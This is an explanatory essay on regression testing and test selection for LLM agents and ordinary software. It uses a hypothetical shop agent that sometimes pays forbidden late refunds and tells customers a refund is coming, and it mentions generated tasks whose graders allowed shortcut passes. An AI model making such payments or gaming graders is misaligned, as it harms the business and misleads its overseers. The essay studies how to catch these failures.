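| Failure rate before the fix | Chance that an unfixed agent passes one trial | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
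| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

To use the table, the team needs the failure rate, which it can only estimate by running the unfixed agent. If 10 of 50 trials fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. At 11%, the team would need 26 passes, not the 14 needed at 20%.

Fourteen passes also don't show that the failure is gone. They are good evidence that the rate has fallen below 20%, but an agent that still pays out one time in 20 would pass all 14 trials about half the time. The evidence is weaker if the team keeps rewording the prompt until a version passes. If ten edits had no effect and each got 14 trials, at least one would pass every trial about 36% of the time. A team that has tried many wordings should retest the winning version with new trials.

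Keeping the test raises the question of how often to pay to run it. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* gives an invented but realistic example set at an insurer. A coding agent's standing instructions include a line that forbids it to log the contents of requests or responses, because doing so might expose personal data. One eval asks the agent to add logging to the claim status page. Somebody later shortens the instructions and drops the line, because two other safeguards seem to cover it. The agent then logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. The other safeguards miss it because they check only fields tagged "personal data", but the eval fails and blocks the change.

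The sample script for this eval runs each case once. That works if dropping the line makes the agent log the data nearly every time. If the agent logged the data in only one run out of five, the script would let the change through 80% of the time. The script also runs every night, which helps because a failure that occurs in 20% of runs has about a 96% chance of showing up within 14 nights. By then the team may have made a dozen other changes, and it will have to work out which change caused the failure.

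Anthropic suggests that teams compare the regressions they catch in continuous integration with those they find in production. If teams also noted whether each production failure already had a test, they would start collecting the evidence that is missing for ordinary software.

### Replaying the recorded failure

A similar problem arises in random testing, where a program generates sequences of calls and checks whether anything breaks. Rerunning the generator is not a regression test, because it will generate different calls. *Random Test Generation of Application Programming Interfaces* (2022) offers two solutions. Testers can rebuild the failing sequence and keep it as an ordinary test. Or they can keep the random generator and collect statistics on how long it must run to reveal a bug of that kind, so that they know how long it should run without a failure after a fix. The table of passes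 applies the statistical solution to an agent.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, instead rebuild the failure from a recording. Their tool saves the input and output at each of an agent's "boundaries", which are the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. A developer can later run some boundaries live with new code and replay the recorded outputs for the rest, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay.

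The recording of the day-41 refund includes the model's $80 request to the payment tool. Suppose the shop adds a guard to the tool so that it refuses any refund after 30 days unless the database shows a manager's approval. The replay sends the recorded request to the live payment tool, so the old version pays every time and the new version refuses every time. Without the recording, the failure appeared in 20% of trials. With it, the failure appears in every trial of the old tool, because each replay starts from the model's bad decision. One run before the fix and one after it are therefore enough, as they were for the refund function.

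Kohl and colleagues' mocks can test the same guard, but Chronicle saves the developer from inventing the model's replies by using recordings of what the agent really produced.

Chawla and Koul tried Chronicle on six small incidents. In one, an agent used the order number as the refund amount. In another, an agent that was supposed to sell about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the test failed on the original code, passed once the tool had a guard, and still passed after harmless edits. When they also replayed every boundary from the recording, including the tool, the test failed with or without the guard because the tool's code never ran.

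These results show only that the mechanism works. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the guards and the checks themselves, and acknowledge that they did not measure fault detection in general. The six incidents used a simulated model that returned fixed replies, so the perfect repeatability over 20 replays was partly a result of the setup. Each agent took only three steps, with none of the loops and retries that make real failures hard to reproduce.

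A second experiment shows how little of a guard's behavior a single recording tests. Chawla and Koul made 192 faulty versions of the guards, each with one small fault. The tests caught 51. Another 31 faults changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label, but the guard still blocked the action. No test based on these recordings could have caught the remaining 110, because they did not change the guard's decision on the recorded input. None of the faults that the tests missed would have allowed the original bad action.

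The shop's old mistake belongs with the 110. If somebody changes the guard from "30 or less" to "less than 30", the day-41 replay will still pass, since both versions refuse a refund on day 41. The shop also needs an ordinary test for day 30, which takes almost no effort because the guard is ordinary code.

The replay also can't check a new prompt or a new model, because it reuses the request that the old model made after reading the old prompt. If the developer runs the model live instead, the randomness comes back, so the test needs 14 passes again.

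If the new code calls a recorded step more or fewer times than before, Chronicle stops with an error, and the developer has to make a new recording. It does not detect a change only in the order of the steps. A tool that reads the clock or a database may also behave differently on the day of the replay. Suppose the shop records a day-12 refund to check that the guard allows it. If the payment tool calculates the order's age from today's date, the test will start to fail about three weeks later. The replay therefore needs the same fixed clock and harmless payment tool as the day-41 test case.

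Chronicle gives the shop a reason to prefer a fix in code wherever code can express the rule. With the guard in place, the shop doesn't lose the money even if the agent still requests the forbidden refund in 20% of these conversations. But the guard cannot stop the agent from telling the customer that a refund is on its way. Because that failure is in the text the model writes, the team still has to work on the prompt and run repeated trials.

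### Testing other customers' stories

The team wants the agent to refuse late refunds in general, but one recorded conversation tests only one example. A prompt that mentions speakers, or that happens to answer this customer's argument, could pass the day-41 case and fail with the next customer. The team needs to know what triggered the failure before it can write other cases that would trigger it again.

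*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) automates this search. When an agent fails a task, a language model reads the trace and proposes an explanation with four parts: what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done. The system then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the condition but change other details. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and stopped without saving the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and write the results to a different kind of file. If the agent again stops without saving, the explanation gains support.

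For the shop, the proposed condition might be that a customer gives a sad reason for missing the deadline. In sibling cases, a customer could try to return a coat on day 35, citing a death in the family, or a kettle on day 60, citing a stay in hospital. If the agent pays in those cases too, the team should fix how it responds to sad reasons. If it never does, the cause may be specific to the speaker order, such as a badly written product page.

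Huang and colleagues had enough budget to start sibling tests for 119 explanations. They drew no conclusion about 25 of these because they tested fewer than three siblings for each. Among the other 94, the error never recurred in 48 cases, recurred in fewer than two thirds of the siblings in 26, and recurred in at least two thirds in 20. Two thirds was the threshold for calling an error a behaviour of the agent. The tests therefore gave no support to about half of the 94 explanations. A team that reads one trace and immediately adds a rule to the prompt may well be treating a problem that won't occur anywhere else.

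Some of those 48 errors could still be habits that appear only occasionally. The system ran each task three times and counted an error as recurring in a task if it appeared in any of the runs. If an agent makes an error in 20% of its runs on each of three siblings, there is a 13% chance that the error never appears and only a 48% chance that it appears in two or more siblings. For a failure rate of 10%, the chances are 39% and 18%. If the shop copies the method, it should run each sibling more than three times before deciding that a failure was a one-off.

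Generated tasks need checking as well. ProbeAgent's automatic check resembles the convention's "see it fail, see it pass" because a reference solution has to pass the test and an agent that does nothing has to fail it. Over 1,451 attempts to build a task, this check rejected 349 candidates. A separate agent then reviewed the instructions and the grader, and rejected another 638 that had passed the automatic check. The most common fault, found by the reviewer in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. The automatic check could not reveal these shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor the idle agent tried them.

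If the day-41 test covered only the refund records, it would fail the idle-agent check, because an agent that never answers the customer also pays no refund. So the shop should make the test also require the agent to reply and offer to ask a manager. Someone should also read a few of the passing traces, in case the agent has found a way to pass that the team would not accept.

Once the team has good siblings, it can use some while it edits the prompt and hold back the rest for a final check, much as Rehan did with hidden tests. The siblings it keeps will cover more of the problem than 14 repeats of one conversation, but they can't cover every story a customer might tell.

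### Refunds the agent should still pay

A fix to a refund function affects only the code that calls it, but a new line in an agent's prompt can affect every conversation. For example, an agent firmly instructed to refuse some requests may start to refuse others that it should accept.

Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude.ai. The team wanted the model to search when it needed current information and otherwise answer from memory. Testing only one of these behaviours would have pushed the model towards searching for almost everything or almost nothing. The team therefore wrote evals for both, using questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as "who founded Apple?" Finding a good balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evals, and the team still adds examples as problems come up.

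The shop already has a day-12 case in which the refund is due. But an agent could pass that case and the day-41 case by refusing every refund after day 30, even one a manager has approved. A better case to pair with the day-41 case would keep the same customer, order and story but add a manager's approval to the database. To pass both, an agent has to check for the approval, as the policy requires.

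The partner cases may need more trials than the original failure did. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a month, of which 50 are late and have no approval. At a failure rate of 20%, the agent wrongly pays ten of them. A stricter prompt stops all ten, but it also makes the agent refuse 2% of the 950 refunds that are due, so 19 customers a month don't get money the shop owes them. An agent with this new fault would pass 14 trials of a partner case about 75% of the time. The shop would need 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one wrongful refusal. Refunds that are due are its most common kind of request, so it can spread these trials over many different orders and judge them together as a slice.

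## How software projects choose which tests to run

A project that adds a test for every bug will eventually have more tests than it can run after every change. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at T-Technologies, a software company whose largest repositories receive up to 100 commits a day. The full set of user-interface tests for one of its projects takes 202 minutes, so running it 100 times back to back would take two weeks.

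Teams often combine test selection with test prioritization. They rank all their tests by how likely each one is to fail, start at the top and stop when time runs out.

Early research on test selection looked for methods that could guarantee the skipped tests would have found no bugs. Some of the largest software companies now use methods that sometimes skip a useful test, and they measure how often this happens.

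### Selection with a guarantee

Rothermel and Harrold call a selection method safe if it always selects every test whose output would be altered by a change to the program. If a change alters the output of *n* tests in a suite and a method selects *m* of those *n*, its inclusiveness is 100 × *m*/*n* percent. A safe method has an inclusiveness of 100% for every program, change and suite.

Developers care about faults, not changed outputs as such. A safe method selects every test that could reveal a fault if three conditions hold:

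- The old program passed every test. A test that already failed may go on producing the same wrong output, and a method that looks for altered outputs can skip it.
- The developers can recognize obsolete tests. Suppose the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days and nobody updates the refund function. No code has changed, so a safe method selects nothing, although the function is now wrong.
- Nothing except the code has changed since the old run, which is the controlled regression testing assumption.

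Even then, safe selection will miss any fault that no test in the suite can reveal.

In 1997, Rothermel and Harrold published an algorithm and proved that it is safe under conditions like these. The algorithm uses a control flow graph, a diagram of a program with a point for each statement and arrows to the statements that can run next. Developers first run all the tests on the old program and record which arrows each test follows. After a change, the algorithm walks through the old and new graphs side by side. When it reaches a statement that differs, it selects every test that followed the arrow to that statement in the old program.

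The shop's refund function has one condition ("30 days or fewer?") and two outcomes, a full refund or zero. If a programmer adds a line that writes to a log before the function returns zero, the graphs of the old and new versions match until the start of the zero-refund branch. Only the "one day late" test reached that branch, so the algorithm selects it and skips the "last day" test.

If a colleague instead changes "30 or less" to "less than 30", the graphs differ at the condition. Both tests reach the condition, so the algorithm selects both, although only the result of "last day" changes. Rothermel and Harrold define precision as the share of unaffected tests that a method leaves out. The algorithm selects the only unaffected test here, so its precision for this change is 0%, while its inclusiveness is 100%.

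Some waste is unavoidable. No algorithm can work out, for every program and every change, exactly which tests will produce a different output. A safe method therefore has to select any test that might. More detailed analysis can rule out more tests, but the analysis takes time too, and selection saves money only if it costs less than running the tests it skips. (If people have to carry out the tests by hand, two hours of automatic analysis may still be a good price for saving one hour of testing.)

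### From a changed file to the affected tests

A cheaper method looks at whole files instead of statements. Suppose the shop's refund software has grown to five files:

- The date file counts the days since delivery.
- The policy file uses the date file to decide whether a refund is due.
- The payment file sends money to a customer's card.
- The refund file uses the policy file and the payment file to handle a request.
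- The email file writes order confirmations and uses none of the others.

The policy, payment, refund and email files each have one test. In a dependency graph of this software, an arrow runs from each file or test to every file it uses directly.

To find the affected tests, a tool starts at the changed file and follows the arrows backwards. If somebody changes the date file, the tool first finds the policy file, which uses it. It then finds the policy test and the refund file, which both use the policy file. Finally, it finds the refund test, which uses the refund file. The search ends there because nothing uses a test. The tool runs the policy and refund tests and skips the other two.

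| Changed file | Other files affected | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Policy, refund | Policy, refund |
| Policy | Refund | Policy, refund |
| Payment | Refund | Payment, refund |
| Refund | None | Refund |
| Email | None | Email |

If developers change both the date file and the payment file before the next run, the tool has to run three of the four tests. It selects more tests when developers batch more changes together or change files that much of the program uses. The method is less precise than the 1997 algorithm, because it selects two tests even when developers only correct a spelling mistake in a comment in the date file.

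The file method is safe only if the graph contains every dependency. Suppose the policy file reads the number 30 from a settings file that is missing from the graph. If somebody changes the 30 to 3, most refunds stop, but the tool finds no tests to run. Plyusnin and colleagues note that selection based on coverage maps, which record the code each test runs, typically ignores changes to configuration files. Their own system runs tests when a settings file changes, and skips them only for changes that cannot affect the program, such as edits to documentation.

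Google builds its graph from dependencies that developers have to declare. A build file lists the packages that each piece of software or test needs, and Google's build tool, Bazel, uses these lists to build the software. Google's test system follows the same lists backwards to find the tests that a change affects, so it doesn't need to record which lines of code each test runs.

### Scoring an order of tests

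Researchers usually compare orderings by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TFₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

Here *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number of faults, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault *i*. Suppose there are five tests and two faults. If the first test reveals one fault and the third test reveals the other, the score is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7. If the fourth test is the first to reveal one fault and the fifth is the first to reveal the other, the score is 1 − 9/10 + 1/10 = 0.2.

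A random order has an average APFD of 0.5 if only one test reveals each fault. In a large suite, 1 minus the APFD is roughly the share of the suite that has to run before the average fault appears, so at an APFD of 0.9 the average fault appears about a tenth of the way through.

The formula treats all tests as equally long and all faults as equally important. It also requires knowing which tests reveal which faults, but most projects have data only on which tests failed. Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, follow the common practice of counting each failing test as a separate fault. This can be misleading. If one mistake makes 50 tests fail, an order that puts one of them first and the other 49 last will score badly, even though the developer learns of the mistake from the first test.

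APFD also assumes that the whole suite runs. For teams that stop early, Plyusnin and colleagues use a normalized version:

NAPFD = p − (TF₁ + … + TFₘ)/(nm) + p/(2n)

The new term *p* is the share of faults found before the stop, and TFᵢ is 0 for a fault that the run misses. If the run finds every fault, *p* is 1 and the two formulas agree. On the company's data, the ranking by Plyusnin and colleagues' model had an APFD of 0.95. When they ran only the top 50 of about 6,600 tests, the NAPFD was 0.47. Most failing tests were near the top of the list, but many of them were not in the first 50.

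### A month of testing at Google

Google uses a dependency graph to choose tests on a very large scale. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company's developers committed code about once a second and that its central test system ran about 150 million tests a day. The numbers of commits and tests were both growing steadily. If both double, running every test on every commit takes four times as much work.

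Google had therefore stopped testing commits one at a time. The system collected changes, typically for 45 minutes at busy times, then ran every affected test once on the latest code. Even so, a single change could affect as many as 1.6 million "test targets", Google's term for a group of one or more tests. Developers sometimes waited up to nine hours for results.

Memon and colleagues studied the 5.56 million targets that changes affected between 11 February and 11 March 2016. About 91% of them passed at least once and never failed. After removing flaky targets, the researchers found that only 68,466, or 1.23%, had revealed a real breakage or a fix. (The paper's text calls this a share of test executions, but its table counts targets.)

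These figures suggest that Google spent most of its testing effort on results it could have predicted, if it had a way to tell in advance which targets were likely to fail. That doesn't mean Google could delete 91% of its tests, because a target that passed all month may be the only one that would catch next month's mistake.

One clue was distance in the dependency graph. In the shop's graph, the refund test is three steps from the date file, because the test uses the refund file, which uses the policy file, which uses the date file. Software usually needs only part of what it depends on, so the effect of a change should weaken with each step. For example, the refund file receives only a yes or no from the policy file, not the number of days.

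Google's graph had distances of up to 43 steps, but targets more than ten steps from the changed code hardly ever broke. Memon and colleagues simulated a rule that skipped those targets. It ran 61% of the targets, saved 42% of the computing resources and missed no breakage or fix. A limit of six steps saved 55%, and they report no misses there either. The second result is harder to understand, because most of the real breakages in their data were five to ten steps away.

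A distance limit gives up the guarantee, since a fault can travel 11 steps. Memon and colleagues warn that the limit of ten may not hold at other companies or even in other parts of Google. They also had no reliable way to identify the change that caused each failure, so they inferred it from the test results.

Memon and colleagues also found from the code's history that files three or more developers had recently changed were more likely to be involved in breakages, and that C++ files were involved more often than Java files. Of the files that developers had changed 42 times, 77% had been part of a change that caused a breakage or a fix. They suggest warning a developer who edits such a file that the probability of a breakage is about 75%, but this seems to confuse the risk of one edit with the combined risk of all 42. If each edit had an independent 3.4% chance of being involved in a breakage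 or fix, about 77% of files would be involved at least once after 42 edits.

### Predicting which tests will fail

Machine learning can combine many such clues into one score for each test. By 2018, Facebook was using this approach, which it calls predictive test selection, on its code changes. The model bases each score on how often the test has failed, how often the changed files have been edited, how many people have edited them, and how far the test is from those files in the dependency graph. The system halved the infrastructure cost of testing changes while reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

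The second figure is higher because one failing test is enough to alert the developer. If a model catches each failure independently 95% of the time, it misses 5% of the changes that break one test, but only 0.25% of those that break two. Failures are not really independent, but the example shows why a report on test selection should specify whether its figures are for failing tests or faulty changes.

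Rothermel and Harrold's proof covers any change that meets its conditions, whereas Facebook's percentages describe how its system performed on past changes. The percentages will stop being accurate if the code or the developers' habits change enough. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes regular retraining on the results of recent changes for this reason.

Google later built a system to find breakages sooner. Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (2025), explain that a test broken by a new change usually took one to two hours to start failing in the company's full test cycles. They added smaller "speculative" cycles, about 20 minutes apart, which work as follows:

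1. The system picks a recent version of the code and uses the build graph to find the targets affected since the last speculative cycle.
2. A model gives each of these targets a score for how likely it is to have newly broken. It uses information such as the target's recent results, the size of the changes, the number of reviewers and the distance in the graph.
3. The system runs the targets with the highest scores.
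4. Full cycles continue in the background and run all the affected targets.

Kondareddy and colleagues tested this on three months of production data. When the system ran the 25% of targets with the highest scores, it caught 85% of the changes that broke something. Running a random 25% caught 56%. Random choice does this well because some changes break many targets. A random quarter has about a 94% chance of including at least one of ten broken targets, but only a 25% chance of including the broken target when there is just one. About half of the breaking changes at Google broke just one target.

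The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. The evaluation used 11 kinds of information that the production model did not have, so the real system may be worse, but probably only slightly. With the extra information, the model gave a target that breaks a higher score than one that doesn't 82.4% of the time, compared with 81.5% without it.

Facebook's test selection saves computing, while Google's mainly saves time, because Google still runs the full cycles. Missing a failure is therefore less serious at Google. If the speculative cycle skips the only test that would have failed, the developer finds out from the next full cycle.

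T-Technologies also runs its full suite every night. Plyusnin and colleagues' model ranks the tests for each commit, and they report its performance in production, averaged over a month, next to that of an older system based on coverage maps:

| Tests run for each commit | Failing tests found | Time for the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 202 minutes |
| 43%, chosen from coverage maps and rules | 21% | 19.5 minutes |
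| 15%, chosen by the model | 95% | 36.2 minutes |
| 0.8%, chosen by the model | 26% | 6.9 minutes |

The paper's abstract emphasizes the result for running 15% of the tests, but the company usually runs no more than 50 tests per commit, or 0.8%. That setting found 60% of the failing tests on historical data but only 26% in production, so most failures went undetected until the nightly run. A team that plans to rely on a very small selection should check it on live changes before trusting the historical result.

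The coverage-map system ran 43% of the tests but found only 21% of the failures, which is strange because a random 43% should find about 43% of them. Its maps may have been out of date, or many of the failures may have had nothing to do with the commit under test. Either way, the result suggests that choosing tests by the code they run can work badly when the conditions for safety don't hold. The times also show that running fewer tests doesn't always shorten the wait, because the company has to compile a test's module before running it and has a limited number of emulated phones to run tests on.

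### What prediction depends on

A predictive system still needs some information about how parts of the code are related, as safe selection does. Google's model ranks only the targets that the build graph has already marked as affected. Without the graph, it would have to score every target in the company's code and could not measure how far each one is from the change. T-Technologies does without a dependency graph by measuring distance in the folder structure. This is much easier to set up, but it works only if developers store related files near each other.

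Builds also have to be repeatable, so that building the same version of the code twice gives the same result. Bazel relies on this, and Google saves much work by storing and reusing the results of each build step. When a build isn't repeatable, the errors can be hard to trace. Kondareddy and colleagues describe a faulty compiler that occasionally produces a bad file without reporting an error. Google's system stores the bad file and reuses it in every immediate rerun, so each rerun fails just as it would if the code were broken. The same build may succeed in another data centre, where the stored copy is different.

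A model trained on such failures will learn the wrong patterns, and flaky tests cause the same problem on a larger scale. Facebook warns against training a model without first identifying flaky tests. Google goes further and tries to find the change that caused each breakage by rerunning the test on versions of the code between the last pass and the first failure. It then reruns a sample of the results many more times as a check. Engineers reviewed more than 250 changes that the company had automatically reversed and found that the system had identified the wrong change in five cases. Google also waits a week before using the data for training, so that these checks can finish.

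Even with this care, a model needs a very large record to learn from, because real breakages are rare. Google's three months of data contained 120 billion combinations of a target and a test cycle. The target broke in 7.7 million of them, or about one in 15,600, and about 20,000 faulty changes caused these breakages. Even if the shop kept perfect records for years, it would collect far less data than Google did.

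Google's model did best when it trained on three weeks of data, and got worse with four or five. Kondareddy and colleagues had expected old breakages to add noise, because developers have already fixed them and the same ones are unlikely to return. But the differences were small and the results did not rise and fall smoothly, so chance may explain part of them. Plyusnin and colleagues retrain their model every two weeks, although they found that it could go up to six months without retraining and lose little accuracy, except when developers were adding new modules.

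New projects have no failures to learn from, and even old projects have many tests that have never failed. Jungwirth and colleagues studied three large projects: BMW's software for autonomous driving, a code-analysis product called Teamscale, and the open-source platform GitLab. Across them, 39% of the failing tests had no earlier failure on record. A method that reruns only recently failed tests would not select these.

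The researchers instead train a model on the history of the code. When a developer changes the refund file and the refund test in the same commit, the two are probably related. From thousands of such commits, a model can learn which tests belong with which kinds of change. Collecting this training data doesn't require running any tests, so flaky tests can't corrupt it. Commits that mix unrelated changes can still corrupt it, but the researchers found few of these in a sample of 150.

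The model trained on code history had an average APFD of 0.88, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for models trained on failures and about 0.5 for random orders. In BMW's suite of about 6,000 tests, the average failing test ran after roughly 550 tests with the code-history model, 240 with a failure-trained model and 3,000 in random order. The difference between the two kinds of model was not statistically significant on BMW and Teamscale. A failure-trained model needed five weeks of cleaned-up results to match the code-history model on these two projects, and one week on GitLab.

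The new method did worst on tests that developers rarely edit. BMW has acceptance tests that check safety requirements, and developers mostly write them once, so the model has few commits that connect them to any code. When Jungwirth and colleagues included these tests, the failure-trained model did significantly better than the new method. This weakness matters because developers may be least willing to skip tests that check safety requirements.

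Teams still need full runs with all of these methods. If a team never runs the tests that its model ranks low, it cannot find out whether they would have failed. The model will then look more accurate than it is, and the team will train the next version only on results from tests that the last version selected. Jungwirth and colleagues suggest running selected tests during the week and the whole suite at the weekend.

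Full runs still only show how a model handles the faults that developers happened to make. Kondareddy and colleagues note that other researchers have planted faults in software to see whether a selection method would skip the tests that catch them. They consider this an open problem for a model like Google's, which doesn't analyze the code itself. A planted fault has no reviewers or linked bug reports for the model to use.

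## Can tests be chosen for a change to a prompt or a model?

Skipping a test case saves much more testing for an agent than for ordinary software, because a team may have to run each agent test case hundreds of times. But most methods for choosing which tests to skip don't work when the change is to a prompt or a model.

### What one regression check costs

Bhardwaj's estimate of $25,000 to $75,000 for one regression check assumes 50 test cases, $5 to $15 per trial, and about 100 trials per case to detect a fall of 10 percentage points. The 100 doesn't match the formula that the paper cites for it:

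n = (1.96 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With a pass rate p of 90% and a fall δ of 10 points, this gives 190 trials. If the shop knew that its old agent passed exactly 90% of the time, it would only have to run the new one, and about 100 trials would usually be enough to tell 90% from 80%.

Normally the shop has to estimate both versions' pass rates, and the difference between the two estimates includes the errors of both. The paper's other formula, for comparing two versions, gives 215 trials of each version per case. For 50 cases that makes 21,500 trials, which cost $107,500 to $322,500. The shop can halve this by reusing the old version's trials from the last check, as long as nothing else has changed since then, including the supplier's model.

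Checking 50 cases at once also makes false alarms more likely. If each case has a 5% risk of one, the shop should expect two or three even when nothing has regressed. Bhardwaj recommends a standard correction that begins by dividing the 5% by the number of cases. At the resulting 0.1%, the formula for two versions requires 478 trials of each.

Many agents cost far less than $5 to run. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,600 for 2,000 runs of a coding agent, or 80 cents each. At that price, 215 new trials of each of 50 cases would cost $8,600. A team might pay that before a major release, but probably not for every edit to a prompt.

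### Every test case depends on the prompt

Suppose the shop draws a dependency graph for its agent, as it did for its refund software. Every test case has an arrow to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness sends with every conversation) and another to the model. If somebody edits one sentence of the prompt, a tool that follows the arrows backwards will select the whole suite. That selection is correct, because the edit could change the result of any case. Distance in the graph doesn't help choose among the cases either, since each is one step from the prompt.

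A developer could instead guess which cases matter from the wording of the edit, but this can miss cases the edit affects. After adding a sentence about late refunds, a developer might rerun only the refund cases. That sentence is also in the prompt when a customer asks about an exchange or a missing parcel, and it may make the model stricter there too.

Ordinary test selection still works for much of the harness. If a team edits the code of the agent's payment tool, the dependency graph shows which unit tests to run. For test cases that run the model, the team can use stored traces to find the ones where the agent called the tool, since a change inside the tool can't affect a conversation that never uses it. But the traces only cover past trials, and the agent may call the tool in a case where it didn't before. Editing the tool's description is a prompt change, because the harness puts the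 description in the prompt, so it can affect every case.

The shop could split up its instructions so that it can choose tests for some prompt changes. If ordinary code adds the exchange policy only when a customer has opened an exchange request, only the tests for exchanges depend on that text. This doesn't work if the model controls when the policy loads, because it might then load in any conversation.

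### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's report on the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how a chosen set of evals can miss a problem caused by a prompt edit, although only one of the three changes it describes was to a prompt.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. In internal evals, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users said they preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Better test selection would not have helped, because the evals had already shown the loss and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

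The second change, on 26 March, was to the harness. Claude Code normally saves money by caching a conversation, so that the model doesn't have to process all of it again at every turn. The cached copy is gone after an idle hour, so engineers had the harness remove the model's old reasoning when a user came back, which made the first new request cheaper. The harness should have done this once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

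Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The bug had got past reviews and tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week, and the fix came on 10 April. (When engineers later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to review the faulty change, with access to all the relevant code, it found the bug. Opus 4.6 did not.)

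Anthropic could have used a dependency graph to select tests for this change, because it was to ordinary code. But there was apparently no useful test to select, since none resumed an idle session and continued for several turns.

Only the third change bears on test selection. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with a new line in Claude Code's prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

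The line doesn't mention programming, so a developer choosing relevant evals might well pick ones for the length and clarity of answers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the first set. It may have left out the tasks where performance fell, or included them with too few trials to show a small drop. In a broad set of evals, a single 3% drop could also be chance, but that is less likely when it appears in two models.

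Anthropic's remedy is to run a broad suite of evals for every change to the system prompt, so it largely stops choosing tests to suit the change. It also continues to test the effect of individual prompt lines. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes a similar policy with a smaller, fixed set of core tasks and past failures, which the team always reruns in full.

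### Running a few tasks from every slice

Muse and colleagues try to avoid running everything. Their system, CASPER, doesn't try to predict the effect of a change from the text of a prompt. It runs a small sample on the new version and uses the results to decide where to look next:

1. The team runs the whole suite on the old version and keeps the traces.
2. CASPER calculates ten numbers from each trace that describe how the agent worked. For a coding agent, these include the share of turns spent on testing and whether the agent edited the same files as the developers who really fixed the bug.
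3. A search algorithm divides the tasks into slices of 5 to 19. It looks for tasks with similar numbers and the same result, so that the agent solved nearly all of a slice or nearly none of it.
4. After a change, the team runs between one and four tasks from each slice on the new version.
5. A model trained on other changes labels each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged. It uses the change in failures among the sampled tasks and the share of the slice that they make up.
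6. CASPER lists the slices labelled as regressed first. Within each group, it puts first the slices where the agent's behaviour suggests the largest change in its chance of success.

Muse and colleagues tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two changes of model and two edits that the developers of a coding agent had really made to its prompt:

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
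|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt edit | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt edit | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The first prompt edit mostly renamed the command that the agent uses to submit its work and told the agent to finish everything before submitting. With this seemingly harmless edit, the share of tasks the agent solved fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the agent did worse in more than half of the slices. Some of the drop may be chance, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw identical set-ups differ by up to 6.0 points on the same benchmark.

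CASPER's ranking of the slices was better than a random order for all four changes. The researchers measured the area under a curve that shows what share of the regressed slices a developer has found after inspecting a given share of the list. With one task run per slice, the area was 8% to 34% larger than for a random order, and with four it was 37% to 46% larger.

Running one task from each slice takes 52 to 60 of the 500 tasks. The more dependable ranking requires four from each, or 208 to 240 tasks, which is nearly half the suite. The classifier also misses some regressions. On changes left out of its training, it detected between 66% and 88% of the regressed slices. It did worst on the upgrade from Sonnet to Opus, the kind of change that many teams make most often.

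The evaluation favoured CASPER. The researchers compared twelve variants and reported the best one for each change. They also tested the ranking on lists in which half the slices had regressed, although the real share for the Claude upgrade was 7 in 52. They studied only one kind of agent, and they acknowledge that any other kind would need its own behavioural measures; the shop, for example, couldn't compare edited files.

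The definition of a regression is also a problem. Muse and colleagues label a slice as regressed if it has any more failures in one set of results for the new version than in one set for the old. A slice in which the agent solved every task can't improve, so a single chance failure in the second run makes it look worse. Suppose a slice has eight tasks, each with a true pass rate of 95%, and all eight passed on the old version. Even if nothing has changed, there is a 34% chance that at least one will fail in the next run.

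For the same reason, a slice in which the agent failed every task can't get worse. A developer could beat a random order by first inspecting the slices that used to pass. That takes no new trials, so it would have been a better baseline than random order, the only one Muse and colleagues used.

### Choosing tasks without looking at the change

Other methods choose tests without using information about what has changed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) describes an algorithm that, after each test, samples the remaining inputs and picks the one that differs most from those already run. The idea is that similar inputs tend to fail together, so running a second one adds little information.

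The most successful measure of distance uses file compression. If two texts share many phrases, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them alone, so the algorithm treats them as close. With this measure, choosing 500 inputs from 1,000 took only about a minute.

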